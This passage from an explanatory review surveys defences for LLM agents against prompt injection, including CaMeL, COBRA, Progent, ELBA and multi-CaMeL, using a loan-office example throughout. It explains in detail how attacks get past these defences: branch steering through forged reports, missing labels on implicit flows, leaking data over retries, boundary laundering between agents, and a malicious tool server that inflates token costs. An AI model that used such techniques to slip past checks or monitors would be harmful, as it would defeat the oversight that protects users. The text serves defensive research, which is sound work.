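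The matching phase brings a new risk for an office with verified code. The plan above gives the rate as 6, while monthly_payment expects 0.06. ACE has a model write a small layer that translates between the two. A mistake in that layer could send 0.6, which the schema accepts. If an unproved calculator also matches, ACE favors plans that need fewer permissions and don't send data where it shouldn't go. It doesn't check whether anyone has proved the tool correct, so the office would have to add its own rule to prefer proved tools.

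### From a fixed menu to a generated program

Some offices don't need a system that can plan arbitrary tasks. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They describe six narrower patterns based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Five of the patterns range from a model that can only pick from a menu to one that writes programs.

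| Pattern | In the loan office | What a borrower's note can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks an action from a fixed menu and never reads the result | Nothing |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists all the calls before the first one runs | Change the contents of a planned letter |
| Map-reduce | A separate reader answers yes or no about each note, and ordinary code counts the answers | Change the answer about its own loan |
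| Two models | The planner handles the reader's output by name only | Change the value behind the name |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change values and affect which of the program's branches run |

The sixth pattern, context minimisation, deals with a malicious user. For example, a model turns the user's request into a database query, and the software deletes the request before the model writes its reply. A customer who slips a demand for a discount into the request can influence the search but not the wording of the offer.

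The restrictive patterns can cover even a request like "Write to every borrower who is past due." It could be an item on a fixed menu, with a letter written by a person and an ordinary loop to send it. The office would then need no reader or labels, and it could approve the letter once for all 40 borrowers. The office would need something closer to CaMeL only for requests that nobody has foreseen, or for letters that respond to what borrowers wrote. With a menu, the model may still pick the wrong item or misread the rate.

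### The cost in completed tasks and tokens

Reports differ widely on how much work an agent can still complete under CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) says that CaMeL originally completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo. When *SecureClaw* tested it on the same 97 tasks in June 2026, it completed 29, or 30%, while the paper's own system completed 59. The test connected CaMeL's published code to the benchmark through an adapter, which may explain part of the drop. The two figures for CaMeL are too far apart for either to serve as a general estimate.

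Policy checks account for part of CaMeL's lower task completion. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed half as many tasks with its policy checks on as with them off. Their own agent, Randori, always has its checks on and completed about as many as CaMeL did without any. The loss may therefore be due more to CaMeL's design than to labels as such, though the evidence covers only one group of tasks. Attacks on Randori succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Its interpreter is itself verified code, with proofs in Lean about how it tracks labels.

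In the most recent measurement, from October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent coordinates four specialists on industrial maintenance work. They gave every agent CaMeL's structure but set no policies, so they measured only the effect of planning without seeing the data. The completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Working with several agents may have increased the drop, because each agent had to plan without seeing the others' results. Real policies would probably increase it further. The smaller drop for the strongest models suggests that it will shrink as models improve.

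CaMeL also uses more tokens than an unprotected agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. An expensive model needn't process all the extra tokens, since extracting an address is easier than writing a program. Willison points out that the reader could be a small model on the user's machine, which would also keep private data away from the company that runs the planner.

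The cost can be much higher when an agent operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compared CaMeL and FIDES on 17 such tasks. CaMeL used 35 times as many output tokens as the unprotected agent, mostly because its planner had to write long programs that allowed for everything the screen might show. The whole run cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES, probably because the FIDES planner has to run again after every step. Both systems had up to five attempts at each task, so comparing them with each other is more reliable than comparing either with the unprotected agent.

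Some of the tasks lost to these designs are easy to recover. A planner that writes its program in advance never sees the tools' results but must know what form they will take, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added a full description of each tool's output. Rai found the same need when testing models that write scripts. For verified code, the postcondition already contains most of this information.

Most of the remaining failures happened because the program lacked a step that the data made necessary. In others, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. An ordinary agent might have noticed the substitution, but the program had no check for it and continued. In the loan office, the same mistake could send this month's reminders to the people who were late last month.

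## How data can still steer a fixed plan, 2026

A program can use data for the wrong dates by accident, but an attacker can also cause this error on purpose. Fixing the plan in advance prevents untrusted data from adding a call, but the data still supplies the plan's values, and some of those values determine which planned calls run.

Suppose the loan office learns about payments from free-text reports that an outside company sends. The officer asks for a reminder to everyone who is late, and the planner writes:

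```python
for loan in find_loans(borrower="any", status="open"):
    status = ask_reader(
        "According to this report, is the loan current or past due?",
        loan.payment_report,
        output_type=Literal["current", "past_due"],
    )
    if status == "past_due":
        send_notice(loan_id=loan.id, text=REMINDER)
```

Ms Hale has paid on time, but someone forges the report on her loan. The reader returns "past_due", and Ms Hale gets a reminder. The planner wrote every call that ran. The call to send_notice also meets all three conditions that the office set for it: the loan number comes from the ledger, Ms Hale may read the letter, and the letter's wording is fixed. Those conditions cover the call's arguments, but the forgery changed only the decision to make the call.

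The attack leaves control-flow integrity intact because the report did not influence the plan. But it violates data-flow integrity, which requires arguments and decisions to stay within what the user authorised, whatever the untrusted data contains.

Benchmarks can hide the difference between attacks that need new calls and attacks that misuse the plan's own calls. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97, the attack needs a call that the plan would normally never contain, so a fixed plan stops it without labels. Only the other 47 test whether data can misuse the calls already in the plan. Some of the 97 can still succeed. When the task was to read a file and follow its instructions, CaMeL's planner sometimes wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, which let the file choose the calls. Two such attacks succeeded with the policy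 checks off.

### Branch steering

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues named this kind of attack "branch steering" in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (January 2026), a paper about agents that operate a computer through its screen. The attacker falsifies what the agent observes, so that the program takes a branch the planner wrote for a different situation.

Screen agents are especially exposed because their planner must write the whole program without seeing the screen. In CaMeL-NOVA, the design Foerster and colleagues tested, the planner writes questions into the program, such as "Is a cookie notice visible?" A vision model describes the screen, another model call compares the description with the planner's prediction, and the answer determines which branch of the program runs.

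The design depends on these branches. On 60 tasks that the vision model could do by itself, CaMeL-NOVA succeeded on 58% within three attempts, compared with 18% without the guidance on checking and branching. But each branch that depends on a model's answer gives an attacker another answer to falsify. The average CaMeL-NOVA plan had 39.7 branches, of which 24.2 depended on a model's answer. The averages for AgentDojo plans were 3.7 and 1.9.

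Policies are also harder to write for actions on a screen. A policy for send_notice can refer to the recipient and the text, but a click has only coordinates, and the same click might open a tab or confirm a payment. Foerster and colleagues therefore left policies out and tried to catch false observations with two checks. One compared the vision model's answer with the underlying structure of the web page, and the other also queried a second vision model.

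They tested these checks against two kinds of attack. In one, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, which nearly every browsing plan has a step to close. Without the checks, the agent went to the attacker's site whenever the plan handled notices in the usual way. The first check flagged 6 of 10 such attacks and the second flagged 5. Some attacks failed because the plan searched only for buttons, so the checks may deserve less credit than these figures suggest. The checks also raised false alarms on 4 and 3 of 17 harmless tasks, respectively, almost always by mistaking a real cookie notice for a fake.

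The other attack altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the vision model clicked the wrong link elsewhere on the page and gave a plausible reason. This got past even the stronger check. It was a single demonstration against a small open model whose internals the attacker could use, so it doesn't show how often the attack would work.

How much an attacker gains depends on what the plan already contains.

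| Attacker's aim | What the plan must already contain | Answers to falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agent to a malicious site | A routine step, such as closing a notice | One |
| Make the task fail | A step that searches the screen | One |
| Move money or submit a form | That transfer or submission | At least two, which must agree |
| Leak data | A step that reads it and a step that sends something | At least two |
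| Add an action that isn't in the plan | Not possible | None would be enough |

The loan office's reminder is easier to misuse than a transfer on a screen. The program takes the loan number from the ledger and already contains the call to send_notice, so one false answer is enough to send the letter.

### A label that goes missing

CaMeL can defend against the forged report because its interpreter labels conditions as well as values. A call inside the "if" carries the label of the report that the condition depends on. The office could add a fourth condition to its policy, requiring the officer's approval whenever the decision to send a letter depends on an outside report.

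But the planner might have written the last two lines of the program differently:

```python
    send = True
    if status == "current":
        send = False
    if send:
        send_notice(loan_id=loan.id, text=REMINDER)
```

This version sends the same letters. If the report contains "current", the program changes send to False, and the new value gets the report's label. If the report contains "past_due", the program skips that line, so send keeps its original value and trusted label, without the report's label that the office needs in this case. The last condition then appears to depend only on the planner's own code, and the policy allows the letter.

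This is an implicit flow. Nothing copies the report into the variable, but the unchanged variable still reveals what was in the report. Computer scientists described the problem in the 1970s. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, which first appeared in February 2026, Garby and colleagues showed that CaMeL has this problem because its interpreter updates a variable's label only on the branch it takes. In their example, an outsider can learn whether an account balance is above a threshold, although the policy forbids sending anything that depends on the balance.

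They also found that CaMeL could lose an untrusted value's label when a program inserted the value into a longer string. The program that answered borrowers' explanations built its letters this way, so a false confirmation that a loan had been repaid might have gone out without the officer's approval.

An attacker can't make the planner choose the leaky version of a program, which limits the danger. But both versions are natural ways to write the program, and they behave identically until a policy has to block one of them.

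### Noninterference

Fixing such gaps one by one doesn't show whether others remain. Garby and colleagues instead built a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved that every program written in it satisfies a form of noninterference. If two runs differ only in their untrusted data, every output labeled trusted should be the same in both. Likewise, changing a secret should not change anything the public can see.

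A model draws its tokens at random, so runs with identical inputs can end differently, and the property has to compare probabilities. A policy check may also stop a program, and whether it does can depend on the untrusted data. The property allows this one kind of influence, which is why its full name is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference.

To state it formally, take an observer who can see only values with labels up to some level m. Write s ~ s′ if two starting states differ only in values that this observer can't see. Let μ(o) be the probability that the program, started from s, finishes with the observer seeing outcome o, and let μ′(o) be the same for s′. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, because the program may never finish. The property requires that

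if s ~ s′, there is a function ω with Σ ω(o) ≤ 1 such that μ(o) ≤ ω(o) and μ′(o) ≤ ω(o) for every o.

The smallest candidate for ω takes the larger of the two probabilities for each outcome, so the condition amounts to

Σ max(μ(o), μ′(o)) ≤ 1.

Suppose a program that receives one payment report sends a letter with probability 0.6 and holds it with probability 0.4. With another report, it sends the letter with probability 0.6, holds it with probability 0.3 and stops without doing either with probability 0.1. The larger probability of sending plus the larger probability of holding is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the property holds. If the second report instead gave 0.5 for each, the sum would be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the property would fail because the report had influenced the outcome. If the program always finishes with both reports, the property requires the two sets of probabilities to be identical.

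The proof is in Lean and covers programs that a model writes while the agent is running. LLMbda programs can't reassign variables, but they can add to the conversation with the model, which raises the same problem as reassignment. If a secret condition leads to a new message in a public conversation, the interpreter stops the program. Relabelling the conversation as secret at that point would not prevent a leak, because the conversation would have stayed public in a run where the condition was false.

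The theorem doesn't guarantee that an untrusted report is true, and it doesn't cover what an outside server does, because it treats tools and data sources as part of the program. A program can also declare an untrusted value trusted with a command called endorse. The planner decides what to endorse before it sees any data, but an endorsement can still let an attack through. Both successful attacks on Randori, the agent written in LLMbda, involved a task to make whatever payment a file specified, and the planner had endorsed the file's contents. Banning endorsement blocks the attack but prevents some legitimate work. In tests without attacks, the ban lowered completed runs from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. Endorsement weakens only the guarantee about trust, so the proof that secrets don't reach public outputs still holds.

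### Retries

Whether a program stops also reveals information, but at most one bit per run. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL can repeat this leak. Its interpreter runs inside an ordinary loop that retries after a failure, and the loop carries no labels. If a secret determines whether the policy blocks an attempt, each attempt can reveal another bit of the secret. Thirty bits would be enough to identify a nine-digit account number, since 2³⁰ is more than a billion. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes back, which reduces the leak but provides no formal guarantee.

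Randori instead runs each draft of the program on invented data until one works, then runs that program once on the real data. This also helps the loan office, because a program that fails halfway through a batch of letters and starts again may send some of them twice.

### How much a small answer can carry

The forged payment report could only choose between two words. This suggests a simple rule: let untrusted data through if it has a small enough type. No instruction fits into "past_due", so the rule does keep a borrower's sentences away from the planner. But small answers add up. A field with four permitted values carries two bits at most, but a form with ten such fields can carry

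10 × log₂ 4 = 20 bits,

which allows 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If the program uses the fields together, a form that looks harmless field by field could single out one customer in a million.

How far an attacker can steer the plan also depends on how many answers they can influence. If a separate reader classifies each of 40 notes as "illness", "job loss" or "other", a malicious note controls only its own answer, or about 1.6 bits. If one reader classifies all 40 notes together, the same note could influence all 40 answers, or about 63 bits.

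The number of bits says how many outcomes an attacker can choose from and nothing about how bad they are. If L(v) is the loss when a field wrongly has the value v, an attacker who controls the field can cause a loss of

max L(v), taken over all permitted values v.

A single bit in a field can decide whether to send a default notice, so the office would do better to examine the worst permitted value of each field than to limit the number of bits.

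Garby and colleagues consider FIDES's allowance for such small answers defensible but hard to audit, because a reader of a run's record can't tell an intended exception from a real leak. They propose making each exception an explicit program step that compares the value with a fixed list, endorses it if it is on the list and otherwise leaves it untrusted. They haven't yet proved the limit of log₂ n bits for a list of n values. The method also doesn't suit account numbers or amounts, which their banking agent needed most.

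Foerster and colleagues had to widen the FIDES exception to use it on a screen. The FIDES planner chooses one step at a time and couldn't branch if every yes-or-no answer stayed hidden, so they let it see those answers. But with unlimited queries about the same hidden text, a planner could eventually reconstruct all of it, so they limited each hidden value to five uses and each run to 70 calls. These limits cap the total leak, but a run could still reveal dozens of answers, and any one of them could be the decision an attacker cares about.

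### COBRA: permissions for each branch

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) proposed a defence called COBRA. It limits what each branch can do, since an attacker may still choose which branch runs.

The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved. Before the program runs, a model that has seen no untrusted data gives each branch a list of permitted sites, tools and argument values. During the run, software combines the limits of nested branches and withdraws a branch's permissions when the program leaves it. Two programs check all web requests and tool calls and reject any outside the current limits. A click alone doesn't show what it will do, but a click that confirms a payment usually produces a web request that identifies the operation.

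Zingrillo and colleagues also built STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks with attacks of this kind. Only 74 of its 199 attack set-ups work on agents without COBRA's features.

| Agent | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that looks at the screen before each step | 67 of 74 |
| CaMeL-NOVA | 65 of 74 |
| COBRA with the relevant protection switched off | 174 of 199 |
| COBRA | 0 of 199 |

A fixed plan without limits on its branches barely helped. COBRA kept 97% of its usefulness on tasks without an attack and wrongly blocked 4 of 138 harmless runs. The same team designed the attacks and the defence, so the zero mainly confirms that each protection works as intended.

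COBRA's guarantee depends on the limits being correct, and a model writes them. In 30 cases checked against limits that people had worked out beforehand, the model's limits were right in 28, too strict in one, and in one allowed an operation that the user hadn't authorised.

COBRA also does not establish whether a branch condition is true. If the plan permits a reminder whenever a report says "past_due", the forged report still triggers one. COBRA's planner is supposed to detect such conditions and ask the user before it commits to a plan. In a follow-up test on 11 tasks with a missing value, COBRA completed 10 when a simulated user supplied the value. When the user told it to rely on the record on file instead, it stopped safely every time and completed none. No attack succeeded in either case. For the loan office, this suggests that COBRA would work well if the officer listed the late borrowers,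 but might refuse to take the list from the reports.

COBRA's checks also need a detailed description of each website. In one outside benchmark, all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded when COBRA had only a list of allowed sites, but it blocked them all when it had descriptions of the sites' operations. Two further attacks depended on the meaning of free text, which COBRA doesn't check. It also can't detect what a dishonest server does with a legitimate call, and its two checking programs don't cover email sent outside the web or changes to local files.

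COBRA also completes fewer tasks than an ordinary agent. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles and up to five attempts per task, it completed 38.8% of 361 computer tasks. The ordinary agent, using the same model, completed 51.0%.

### Agents that call other agents

Splitting the work between several agents gives data another way to steer a plan. Suppose one agent reads the loan records, another sends letters and a coordinator instructs them both. Each agent uses CaMeL. The coordinator's program fetches a borrower's note and sends it to the letter agent after the words "Send a reply to this explanation". The coordinator's planner never sees the note, but the letter agent treats the whole message as a request from its user, so its planner reads the note and can add calls because of it.

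Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. In a test with three such agents, they used a planted instruction to make the agents send job applicants' details to an outsider. They also proved that in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted source, some request will let untrusted data change an agent's plan if the agents can pass results on in their instructions.

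The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving planner reads only the instruction, such as "Send a reply to the explanation provided", and its program fetches the values later. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It also keeps the labels on the values, so an office could enforce one set of policies across all its agents.

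Multi-CaMeL was tested against 949 attacks from a multi-agent version of AgentDojo on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without protection, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% amounts to about nine attacks, all of them cases of boundary laundering. That is weak evidence for the size of the improvement, and the stronger argument for multi-CaMeL is that its design blocks boundary laundering. When agents already using CaMeL switched to multi-CaMeL, their completion rate on the industrial maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

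Multi-CaMeL guarantees that data can't add a path to the combined plan of all the agents. It still allows branch steering, so a forged report could determine which of two planned instructions the letter agent receives. The current version doesn't retry failed programs, so it avoids the retry leak. But it uses CaMeL's interpreter, so it has the same missing labels. A value like send in the second reminder program could therefore depend on a forged report, keep its trusted label and end up in an instruction that another agent's planner reads.

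## Limiting what a wrong call can do, 2025 to 2026

None of these designs prevents every wrong call. A model can misread a rate, and a forged report can still affect whether a planned letter goes out. The harm from a wrong call depends on what the tool can do, which the office can limit.

### Tools that only return a value

A side-effect-free tool is one whose only result is its return value. Let σ stand for the state of everything outside the tool, such as records, files and mailboxes. A call with arguments a returns a result r and leaves the world in state σ′:

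(r, σ′) = tool(a, σ)

| Kind of tool | Condition | In the loan office |
|---|---|---|
| Pure computation | σ′ = σ, and r depends only on a | monthly_payment |
| Reading | σ′ = σ, but r may depend on σ | find_loans |
| Writing | σ′ may differ from σ | send_notice |

If the model passes monthly_payment a rate of 0.6 instead of 0.06, the function returns 1,128.25 and nothing else changes. The application can discard the number and call the function again. A call to monthly_payment injected through a borrower's note is just as harmless, since it only produces an unrequested number. Repeating find_loans doesn't change the records either, although the result may differ if a clerk has updated them between calls. Repeating send_notice, however, sends a second letter, and the application can't undo the first by discarding the return value.

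A proof of correctness doesn't by itself show that a tool has no side effects. The postcondition of monthly_payment constrains only the return value, so a version that also sent every principal to the supplier would satisfy it. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a write_file tool that is described as writing text to a file but also reports the text's length to a metrics service. They propose analysing each tool's code to list all its effects, then having software on the user's side compare the list with a policy before every call. For monthly_payment, the list should be empty. So far they have tried this on one real tool server. If a tool runs on the supplier's machine, the user also needs evidence that the machine is running the analysed code.

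A programming language can provide the same assurance. In a pure language, such as Haskell or Lean, a function's type shows which effects it can have. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a calculator that answers each question by having a model write a small Haskell program. The developer requires every program to have the type Int, a whole number. A user might ask the calculator to delete all the files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5. If the model writes a program that does both, the deletion gives the program a different type, and the type checker rejects it before anything runs. Unlike a tool's schema, these types also restrict what the code can do.

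### Drafts and a single gate

Posting a letter will always be a side effect, but the office can separate writing letters from sending them. It replaces send_notice in the model's catalogue with draft_notice, which returns a loan number and a text and does nothing else. The application collects these drafts in a list. The password for the mailing service belongs to one ordinary program, which the model can't call:

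```python
def release(drafts, chosen_loans):
    letters = {}
    for d in drafts:
        if d.loan_id in chosen_loans and d.text in STANDARD_TEXTS:
            letters[d.loan_id] = d.text    # at most one letter per loan
    if officer_approves(letters):
        for loan_id, text in letters.items():
            mail_once(loan_id, text)
```

Here chosen_loans holds the loans the officer has ticked on the screen. If the note on L-1187 leads the model to draft a letter saying L-2093 has been repaid, the draft stays in the list until the program drops it. If the model's work fails halfway, the application can discard all the drafts and start again without anyone getting two letters. The mailing loop can also fail halfway, so mail_once has to record what it has already sent. The gate can't check whether a letter is justified, so a reminder passes even if the officer ticked the loan because of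 a forged report.

This gate is a reference monitor, a small deterministic program that checks every action against a policy before it takes effect. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1972 study for the US Air Force by James Anderson. Anderson required that every access go through the monitor, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to verify. The office meets the first requirement by giving the mailing password only to the monitor. A related principle from 1975, least privilege, is to give each program only the permissions its task requires.

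A gate can also check who supplied each part of a call. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named code repository. Text from the PDFs may fill the body of the report, but only the user may choose the repository. In the paper's system, IntentCap, a model proposes a short-lived permission for one report, and a deterministic checker compares the repository's name with the user's own words. If the name came from hidden text in a PDF and doesn't match the one the user gave, the check fails.

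In a replay of 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, the checker accepted no unsafe action. When Zheng and colleagues merged the sources into one trusted category, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. They haven't yet measured complete attacks on a running agent or tested the checker against attackers who adapt to it.

### Harm without side effects

Even a call with no side effects can return a wrong number that people act on. A borrower wrongly told that the payment is 1,128.25 may turn down a loan they could have afforded.

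Even without an attacker, reading data can also lead to a disclosure if a later call reveals what an earlier one returned. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to set up a project by copying a configuration file from another project, then to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a secret key, so the agent publishes the key too. They observed Claude 4.5 Haiku making this mistake.

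Some read requests leak data, like the one for the invisible image that leaked ChatGPT conversations. If the office adds a tool that fetches current interest rates from any web address, an injected instruction could make the model put a borrower's balance in that address. A request to an outside server therefore counts as a write for security purposes, even if the tool only returns a page. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes suitable rules. The agent may open a fixed address, but not one that contains private data. After it has read sensitive data, it may not contact the outside server at all, because even the choice of page could reveal some of it.

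### A correct answer at 658 times the cost

Repeating a call can be expensive even when it is safe. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) describes an attack in which a tool server makes the model call the same tool repeatedly before the server returns the correct result. The paper reports that this raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times.

The attacker controls the server's descriptions and messages but not the model, the user's request or the application. The attack works as follows:

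1. The server asks the model to add two items to each call: a step number and a long list separated by commas.
2. If the list is complete, the server replies that the task is progressing and asks for the next step.
3. If the model shortens the list, the server asks it to repeat the step properly.
4. After the last step, the server returns the real result, and the model answers the user.

The lists serve only to make the model write more tokens. A limit of M tokens per output doesn't prevent this, because if the server can prolong the exchange to n outputs, the model can still write up to n × M tokens. Zhou and colleagues searched automatically for wordings that kept the model writing without spoiling its final answer.

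The 658 is a ratio of output tokens, the paper's main measure of cost, and comes from a single combination of model and benchmark. Mistral Large normally wrote 87 tokens per query on the Berkeley function-calling tests and wrote 57,255 under attack. The smallest ratio was about 65, for Seed-32B on the other benchmark, ToolBench. Seed-32B wrote more tokens under attack than Mistral did, 85,037, but its ratio was lower because it normally wrote 1,298. The totals under attack, which ranged from about 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per query, are therefore a better guide to an office's possible losses than the ratio.

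The attack produced both the long exchange and a correct answer in 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and benchmark. It also slowed other users' work on the same machines by about half. Models used to detect suspicious behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, probably because the lists looked like a required part of the task. The tests ran in a simulator with prepared tool results, single-tool tasks and six models that are now old, so the figures may be quite different for current commercial agents.

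Limits on total tokens and calls capped the cost but didn't stop the attack, which tended to use up whatever the limits allowed. The loan office can set tight limits because its tools need few calls and little input. One call to monthly_payment should be enough for a payment question, and the tool's pinned schema accepts only three numbers, which leaves no place for a long list. An outside tool that accepts free text is much harder to limit this way.

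### Progent's rules for each call

The office could send all its letters through one gate, but many agents have dozens of tools that change things. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a check in front of every tool. A policy consists of rules that allow or forbid a tool, depending on its arguments. If the officer asks for reminders to everyone who is late, the policy might begin as:

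```text
allow find_loans  when status = "past_due"
allow send_notice when text = REMINDER
```

Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. It would block the false letter about L-2093 because the letter's text doesn't match the reminder.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before it has seen any untrusted data. It can propose changes later, as the agent learns more. Once find_loans has returned the late loans, for instance, the model can limit send_notice to those loan numbers. But a tool result may also contain an instruction to loosen the policy, so Progent compares the old and new versions. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a change from P to P′ automatically only if

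A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks this condition. Any change that would allow a new call needs approval, so between approvals the set of permitted calls can only shrink or stay the same. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

A change can satisfy the guarantee and still be wrong. The first policy above allows a reminder for any loan, so if a borrower's note leads the model to narrow the rule to L-1187 and L-2093, the solver accepts the change even if L-2093 isn't late. Progent also doesn't cover false answers or attacks that need only permitted calls.

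With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. The test simulated a careless user who approved every change. Monotonic confinement offers no protection in that setting, because the model can expand the policy at will. The 1.0% rate is therefore mainly evidence that GPT-4o wrote good policies. With the first policy fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of changes needed approval, so such reviews might be practical.

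*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results may lead to looser policies. The solver can detect a looser policy, but someone still has to reject it.

### An adaptive test on a small model

Progent's best-known result comes from tests with fixed attacks, which had made many defences inside the model look far stronger than they were. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack designed for it. Their injected text presented the harmful action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised, so that the policy writer would permit it. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both the agent and the policy writer. The table shows the average attack success rate over three runs.

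| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Narisetty and colleagues rightly call this "one small-scale data point". They tested one defence with one weak model, eight user tasks per setting and a single handwritten attack. The office tasks didn't test Progent, because the model ignored the injected instructions even without a defence. The adaptive attack may have done worse than the standard one on Slack because its polite wording was less likely to make the agent act at all. The study didn't include attacks optimised by software or attacks that use only permitted calls, and Progent isn't designed to stop the latter.

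Under the standard attack, the protection also cut the share of user tasks that the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Progent had caused little or no drop in GPT-4o's performance, so a small model may write worse policies.

### Checking a program before it runs

Progent checks calls one at a time, so it may stop a task after some of the letters have gone out. If the model writes the whole plan as a program, software can check all of it before any of it runs. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Meijer proposed that agents generate a workflow, verify it and only then execute it.

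In Meijer's main example, a user asks for a summary of their emails. A policy forbids data from flowing from the tool that fetches emails to the body of a message sent outside the company. If a poisoned tool description causes the model to add a step that sends the summary to an outsider, the verifier detects the forbidden flow and rejects the workflow before any emails are fetched. CaMeL and FIDES rely on tool descriptions being trustworthy, but this check works even if a description has misled the model.

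The verifier can only enforce conditions that somebody has written down. Meijer describes a model that is told to delete foo.txt and bar.txt and generates a plan that deletes every text file, because one command is shorter than two. If the postcondition requires only that those two files are gone, the plan satisfies it. The specification also needs a frame condition, which states what must stay the same, in this case all the other files. The loan office would face the same problem with the goal "every late borrower has received a reminder", since a plan that writes to every customer achieves it. The frame condition there is that nobody else receives one. For a side-effect-free tool, the frame condition is that nothing changes.

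Some facts are known only when the program runs, so Meijer expects to need runtime checks too. The article proposes a method but doesn't measure how many attacks it would stop or how many useful plans it would reject.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova built a working system, ELBA, that uses Haskell's type checker as the verifier. The developer writes a library of permitted operations, and every program from the model must have a type that allows only those operations. For the loan office, the library might include:

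```haskell
monthlyPayment :: Principal -> Rate -> Months -> Cents
findLoans      :: Status -> LoanIO [Loan]
review         :: Draft -> LoanIO (Maybe Approved)
sendNotice     :: Approved -> LoanIO ()
```

LoanIO marks operations that may interact with the outside world. It doesn't appear in the type of monthlyPayment, so that function can't have side effects. The model's programs can create a Draft, but only review can turn one into an Approved letter. A program that passes a draft straight to sendNotice doesn't compile. In a citation test, a similar rule let the agent write only entries that came from a trusted database. None of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent.

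A program can call the model again with new data, so the model, unlike CaMeL's planner, doesn't have to write the whole program in advance. Any new program it writes has to obey the same restrictions or stricter ones. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova proved that if Haskell's type system guarantees some property of the effects of every well-typed program, the property also holds when models write parts of the program as it runs.

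The researchers tested ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with an existing Haskell library that tracks provenance labels. None of the standard attacks succeeded, even without policies, because the models ignored them, so the researchers forced the part of the agent that read an injected instruction to treat it as its task. With policies, all four models resisted all 735 of these forced attacks, while without policies between 16% and 42% succeeded, depending on the model. The library checks its labels while the program runs, so type checking alone doesn't explain the perfect score.

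Under these attacks, the agents completed 40% to 48% of their tasks with policies and 67% to 76% without them. In a separate comparison without attacks, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks with its policies on, while CaMeL completed 4 to 6. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it calls the model more often.

### A proof that holds whatever the model does

The software that checks an agent's actions may itself contain mistakes. In *Containment Verification* (May 2026), Moon and Varshney therefore verified the software around the model. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and a small agent framework called PocketFlow.

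In the proof, the model is a procedure without any code. Dafny knows only that it returns some value of the type Action, so the proof has to cover every possible action:

for every reachable state s and every action a, if the software produces an outside effect e, then Policy(s, a, e) holds.

The proof does not depend on how the model chooses its actions, so it still holds if the model is more capable or the injection more persuasive. The policy for PocketFlow lets the agent read files only within one folder, call only listed tools, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. The step limit also caps the number of calls in an attack meant to run up costs. Dafny translates the verified program into the Python code that runs the agent.

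The policy is much simpler than the loan office would need. It checks only whether a tool is on the list, so if send_notice were listed, the false letter about L-2093 could still go out. A useful policy would also have to restrict which loan numbers and texts the tool accepts. Moon and Varshney warn that the guarantee becomes nearly worthless if the list includes a tool that can run any command.

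The four approaches guarantee different things and rely on different assumptions:

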